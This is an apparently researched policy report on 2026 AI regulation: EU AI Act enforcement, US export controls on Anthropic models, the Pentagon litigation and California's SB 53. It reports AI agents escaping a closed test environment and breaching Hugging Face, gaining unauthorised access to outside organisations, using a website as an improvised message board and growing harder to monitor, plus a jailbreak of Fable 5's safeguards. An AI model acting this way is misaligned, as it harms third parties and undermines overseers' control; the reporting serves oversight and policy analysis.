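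The later deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also delays enforcement. If a lab released one model in May 2025 and another in October 2025 and documented neither properly, the Commission could already act on the October model but would have to wait until 2 August 2027 to act on the May model. The delay may matter little, since labs replace their models quickly and may have withdrawn many of the older ones by then.

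### The first requests, August 2026

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on Monday 24 August 2026. Some accounts give the date as 29 August, possibly because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. The earlier date is more likely, because Virkkunen had told Euractiv about them by 26 August.

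The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. The Commission did not name them. A spokesman said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Others did not receive them, because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. The questions covered:

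- how the lab protects its model from theft, whether by people or by an AI
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators, and what it does with safety recommendations from outside
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

The Commission sent informal questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none at all. The Commission wrote to those that had not published the required form and those that had ignored its questions.

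These two sets of questions differ in how easily the AI Office can check the answers. Anyone can see whether a company has published a summary of its training data. But if a lab says its weights are well protected, the AI Office must accept the claim, ask for proof or examine the lab's systems itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

The reporting duty had its first serious test a few weeks before the Commission's powers began. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

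Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were behind the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models had escaped from a closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Anthropic announced the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

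Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The first part of this complaint is probably wrong about the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) both say that OpenAI reported the incident to the Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* also quotes a Commission official telling reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, but this is weaker evidence because the page is on an anonymous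 website. Members of the Parliament and the public may still have had to rely on the blog post, because the Act requires labs to report incidents to the authorities but not to announce them publicly.

Whether OpenAI reported in time is harder to judge. If OpenAI first realised on 16 July that its models were involved, the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches gave it until 21 July, the day of its public statement. If its staff knew earlier, the deadline was earlier too.

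### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether the Act required a report. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models already on it. In Küsters' account, the model was unreleased and the test was internal, so OpenAI had no clear channel for reporting the incident. Küsters sees this as a structural gap, because labs run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation has a better system, in which independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

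But one of the two models OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as the business association DIGITAL SME notes. The exclusion for testing before release is hard to apply to a model that customers are already using. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that labs may not have to report similar ones in future. A lab would have a much better case for not reporting an escape during a test if only unreleased models were involved, even though the danger to the company whose systems they entered would be the same.

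A cybersecurity breach may not count as a serious incident under the Act. The definition in Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper (2025), does not mention such breaches. It does cover serious harm to property, but a break-in at a software company would qualify only if a court accepted that compromised systems or stolen data are harm of that kind. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The Code is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. OpenAI signed the Code, so its duty to report has a firmer basis there than in the Act alone.

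### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

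OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the one incident it reported appears to be the most serious of those known.

If OpenAI's account of the RubyGems case is right, the company may not have broken any rule. The case still shows a weakness in the duty, because the lab is the first to judge whether an incident is serious. If it decides that an incident is minor, the AI Office may never get the facts it needs to disagree. In early September the Commission had urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. Later that month OpenAI disclosed several more cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal procedure for reporting such cases faster.

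### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen made the requests public at a summit in Dublin, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

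According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These may be the October questions rather than a new round.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

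Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This would avoid the dispute over reporting, but the Commission would still have to deal with the Act's exclusion for research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers doubt the Act extends to such research. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers risks from a model's development, such as a model breaking out of a test, as well as risks from its sale and use.

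The companies could also argue that they can't be fined for the incidents because they happened before 2 August 2026. The duties already applied then, but Article 101, which provides for fines, did not. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessments were still inadequate after that date.

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings or fines against a model provider under the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which describes a meeting with national governments on 18 November, mentions a discussion of AI incidents but no enforcement decision. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, and the US government would object to a fine on an American lab, so the lack of fines so far is weak evidence about how strict the Commission will be.

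### A unit of 36 people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in August alone, so the unit has roughly one person per company, and some companies have several models. Other AI Office staff can handle copyright and paperwork, but testing a frontier model takes specialists.

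According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times 36, although the two figures may not count the same jobs.

Critics worry most that a small unit cannot check everything providers claim. In November 2026, according to Uuk's summary, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA sent an open letter to EU leaders. Others who joined them included two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims, for example about compute and test results. They also urged the Commission to follow its requests with all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

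The criticism is largely right about how the system works day to day, since labs assess their own models and decide which incidents to report. DIGITAL SME makes a similar point about the intrusion at Hugging Face, which the public knows about almost entirely from the company responsible. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself but could not identify the source until OpenAI came forward.

The Commission says in general terms that it has built the structures and skills it needs. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, has become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission can also hire outside evaluators and demand the same access a lab's employees have.

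This only partly answers the criticism. With outside help, 36 people could probably examine one or two models thoroughly, and the prospect of such an examination gives every lab a reason to be honest. But they could not routinely check what all the labs declare about all their models. Panel members advise the AI Office and do not replace permanent staff. Much will depend on whether the Commission soon uses its power to evaluate a model, because labs will have less reason to be honest if they don't expect to be inspected.

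### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office can also learn about problems from people outside its own staff and the labs' management. It opened three channels in August 2026 and promises to treat what it receives as confidential:

- **A complaint tool for any person or company.** It covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, which include products whose maker also developed the underlying model. A user could therefore complain about ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both the product and the model. The legal basis is Article 85.
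- **A channel for companies that build on someone else's model.** They can complain that the model's provider has broken its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity, for example. Article 89 gives them this right. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint, it must hear the company's views before it drops the case.
- **A whistleblower tool for people who work with providers.** They can use it to report possible violations securely.

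Companies that build on a model are well placed to notice poor documentation, because they need good documentation for their own compliance. But their products depend on the lab, so they may hesitate to complain, even in confidence. They are also unlikely to know what happens in the lab's internal tests.

The RubyGems case came to light because outside researchers could study traces that OpenAI's agents had left on someone else's systems. When a model misbehaves inside a lab and leaves no such traces, the AI Office may hear of it only from the lab or a whistleblower.

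## US national-security orders against an American lab

The US government acted twice against the American lab Anthropic before the European Commission sent its first formal requests in August 2026. In February and March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its model Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic lost government business as a result. In June, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two newest models. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers worldwide within hours.

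### The export-control order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that could help a hacker.

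The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to a foreign national inside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

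Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported that Anthropic would also have to apply for individually validated licences. These licences cover particular transactions, so they suit a company that ships machines to a few dozen buyers much better than one that serves a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company. BIS can send one without consulting the public or getting the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no such review had taken place in this case, according to S&P Global (2026).

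The Commerce Department had sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those letters concerned particular customers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented. It was also the first known case in which the US government used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

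Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22**, a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.
- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

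The regulation fits the order poorly because it deals with military and intelligence personnel in a few countries, while the order also applied to civilians elsewhere, including in Denmark. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The order also relied on the deemed-export rule. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled model's weights in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Lutnick applied the same idea to people who only typed questions into the model.

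### Why Americans lost access too

US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models in the United States. Anthropic cut off their access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have been enough, because Anthropic would also have broken the order by answering a Brazilian student connecting from Boston. Requests that come through other companies' software are even harder to screen. If a hospital in Ohio had built Fable 5 into the program its nurses use for their notes, Anthropic could have seen the hospital's account, but not whether the nurse using it was American or a Filipino on a work visa. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that the same problem could arise with autonomous agents and any other system that automatically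 sends requests to a controlled model.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone.

### How Anthropic got the order lifted

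Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick in person. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stayed in the background, which reduced friction, according to Bloomberg's sources, quoted by Fortune (2026).

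On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff, but that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 probably came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because officials could draw up a list of the organisations using it, which was impossible for a public product like Fable 5.

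Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In his letter, which Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

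Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also made four commitments:

- to give selected government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, with Anthropic's own staff on hand during the tests
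- to tell the government quickly about significant ways round its safeguards, and to share its reports on misuse before it publishes them
- to set up teams and provide a significant amount of computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier labs

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and the two had tested Fable 5's safeguards together before its release. The computing power and dedicated teams go beyond that work. The promise about future models may matter most, because it gave the Commerce Department influence over releases that its June order did not cover.

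### Whether the danger justified the order

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks.

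Anthropic had helped make this argument plausible by calling Mythos too dangerous for wide release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). An export lawyer argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model, which has both civilian and military uses, is exactly the kind of technology they exist to govern (Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*).

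Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. Its tests showed that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5's release after testing it. Anthropic added that no lab can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

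Anthropic's account of the particular flaw is more convincing than the government's. The government never published its technical evidence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its own tests, but it named models that other researchers can try. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The department then lifted its order after a fix aimed at one technique, which would have been strange if the safeguards had failed more generally.

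But the government could reasonably worry about the abilities that the safeguards block. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Governments and labs have no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, but Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

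### Whether using a model counts as an export

Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls it "novel and uncertain". The strength of that basis depends largely on what Anthropic exports when someone uses Claude.

The government has the strongest case for controlling the weights, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The weights stay on the servers when a customer sends a question, so a control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff but hardly any of its customers.

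The government might also argue that the model's answers are exports. US export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool could count as technology. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves. It did not mention individual answers or name any controlled item that an answer might help build.

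Restrictions on access are the hardest part of such an order to defend. In 2016 BIS explained that a person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received the technology in it, and that potential access is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export controls, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover such access.

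The government's best reply is that a foreign lab could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation, so access might give away part of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the mere chance of distillation should not make access to a model an export.

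Anthropic switched off the models for everyone because of the doubtful claim about foreigners inside the United States. If the order had applied only to people abroad, the company could have blocked foreign internet addresses and kept serving users in the country.

A customer, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so judges may never decide whether they were lawful.

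### What the order changed for other labs

The order influenced other companies without a court's approval. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would give it only to a small group of vetted partners. In July Kessler told Congress that labs now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the formally voluntary June executive order on vetting new models.

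OpenAI's delay also suggests that the administration wasn't simply punishing Anthropic, since officials were putting pressure on its main rival within two weeks of the order. However, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. A general fear of powerful models and a particular dislike of Anthropic may both have played a part.

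Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process and technical standards. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should write one. Without such a law, a lab cannot know in advance how strong its safeguards have to be.

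### The dispute over military use

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic predates Fable 5. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a human decision.

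In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address, so limiting Claude to lawful uses was not enough.

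Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but have no such control over a software company. Anthropic could answer that it was not trying to stop the Pentagon from buying another model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

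Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. The two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal decision on 3 March and Anthropic received notice on 4 March, so some accounts date the designation to February and others to March. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies stopped using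 Claude within days.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A procurement measure that Congress passed out of concern about attacks on Pentagon systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
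| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Safeguards for the company | Written findings and notice to Congress, but no hearing in advance | Notice and a chance to respond, which the Pentagon can postpone in urgent cases |
| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | Anthropic lost on 25 September 2026 |

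Under the 2018 law, a company has 60 days after receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation and the wider federal ban on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't reach it, change it or shut it down, and can't see what soldiers ask it. To replace an old model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud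 providers test before they approve it. By the end of the case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden from its users.

Lin therefore found no evidence that Anthropic was the kind of saboteur that § 3252 describes. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record did not show which alternatives he had considered. The law also did not let him bar all defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, including those whose work did not involve sensitive systems.

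She ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memorandum was strong evidence of retaliation, because it listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The government's behaviour also did not suggest real fear. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed using Mythos in several sensitive settings.

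The ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

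On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so it requires no bad motive.

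Anthropic had argued, as it had in California, that it cannot switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one through training, so a future version might refuse a task that the military considers lawful and necessary. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely, since the alternative was a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

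On procedure, the judges held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice had done no harm. The Pentagon sent the company its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reverse his decision on 3 June. On the free-speech claim, the judges found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as meaning deliberate subversion and deception, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic, however, had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the government's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security.

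Her objection is hard to answer, because every lab shapes its models through training. If that alone can count as manipulation, any AI supplier could qualify as a risk and would stay off the list only by being willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, presumably because it meant the newer law to apply more broadly.

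### How the two rulings fit together

The rulings do not conflict on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, because that statute's definition is narrower.

Lin and the appeals judges differ on why the government acted. Lin pointed to the complaint about the press in the memorandum and to the angry posts of 27 February. The appeals judges could point out that Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic did not accept one contract term by a set time, and carried out the threat when Anthropic refused. Both explanations have good evidence, and both can be true. The contract dispute probably explains why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, while anger at the company's public criticism helps explain why the government also banned it from agencies and contracts that had nothing to do with the military's use of Claude.

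On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and appeals courts refuse most such requests. The designation under the 2018 law stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

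### The two orders compared

| | Export-control order | Supply-chain risk designation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials feared misuse of a model after someone bypassed its safeguards | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | The order took effect on receipt. Officials say they had first asked for a fix or a pause | Hegseth gave three days' warning. Formal notice took effect on receipt, and most of the supporting documents came later |
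| Remedy | Apply for licences, negotiate or sue | Ask the Pentagon to reconsider, then go to court |
| Customers affected | Everyone who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | The Pentagon and its contractors, and at first all federal agencies |
| Duration | Under three weeks | One designation still in force after nine months |
| Cost to Anthropic | Lost sales, a stricter classifier, and staff and computing power for government research | Lost government contracts, and customers who might leave |

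Anthropic had no proper chance to answer the evidence before either order took effect. The Pentagon made its demand clear in advance, and Anthropic knew what would happen if it refused. But Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had to work out what to fix from conversations with officials.

The costs are hard to compare because Anthropic has not published a figure for the June shutdown. In the Pentagon case, it gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, though it had a strong incentive to emphasize possible losses. The designation did not deter investors. In June, three months after the designation began, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. The export order came days after that filing, and Kahn noted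 that it could make investors doubt whether the company would be able to keep selling its best models.

Anthropic got the export order lifted in 18 days by negotiating, while its lawsuits over the designation took about six months and led to one win and one loss. Negotiation worked with the Commerce Department partly because officials wanted things Anthropic was willing to give, such as a better classifier and earlier access to its models. The government also had a reason to settle quickly, since a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. The Pentagon wanted the one concession Anthropic had ruled out, and it could wait because it had other suppliers.

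## Rules outside the EU and how they add up

The export-control order of June 2026 applied to a single company. American labs also face more general rules, through two state laws and several voluntary federal arrangements at home and further laws in the Asian countries where they sell. Like the EU's Code of Practice, many of these rules call for a written safety policy, a report on each new model and a notice to the authorities after a serious incident. They differ more in which models they cover, how fast a lab must report and what it risks by not reporting.

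### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would therefore have all the extra duties in the EU but none in California.

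The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google could not escape by pointing to the modest turnover of one subsidiary, an argument that the AI Act's article on fines may leave open. A large developer has to:

- publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects unreleased weights
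- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The summaries of internal risks matter because California expressly covers models that a lab never releases, while the AI Act is unclear about them.

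As in the EU, the lab sets its own risk thresholds. But once it has published its framework, it must follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The lab can also face a penalty for a materially false statement about its risks, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. It can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

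Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish a basic report on each model and report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

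A lab has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
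- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that labs must report even if it harms no one. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the lab would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. This is a serious weakness, because authorities can do most about a theft before anyone uses the stolen model.

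The public can also file reports through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from 2027 Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary each year.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The changes brought some key definitions into line with California's law, though *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that other provisions differ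 markedly from that law.

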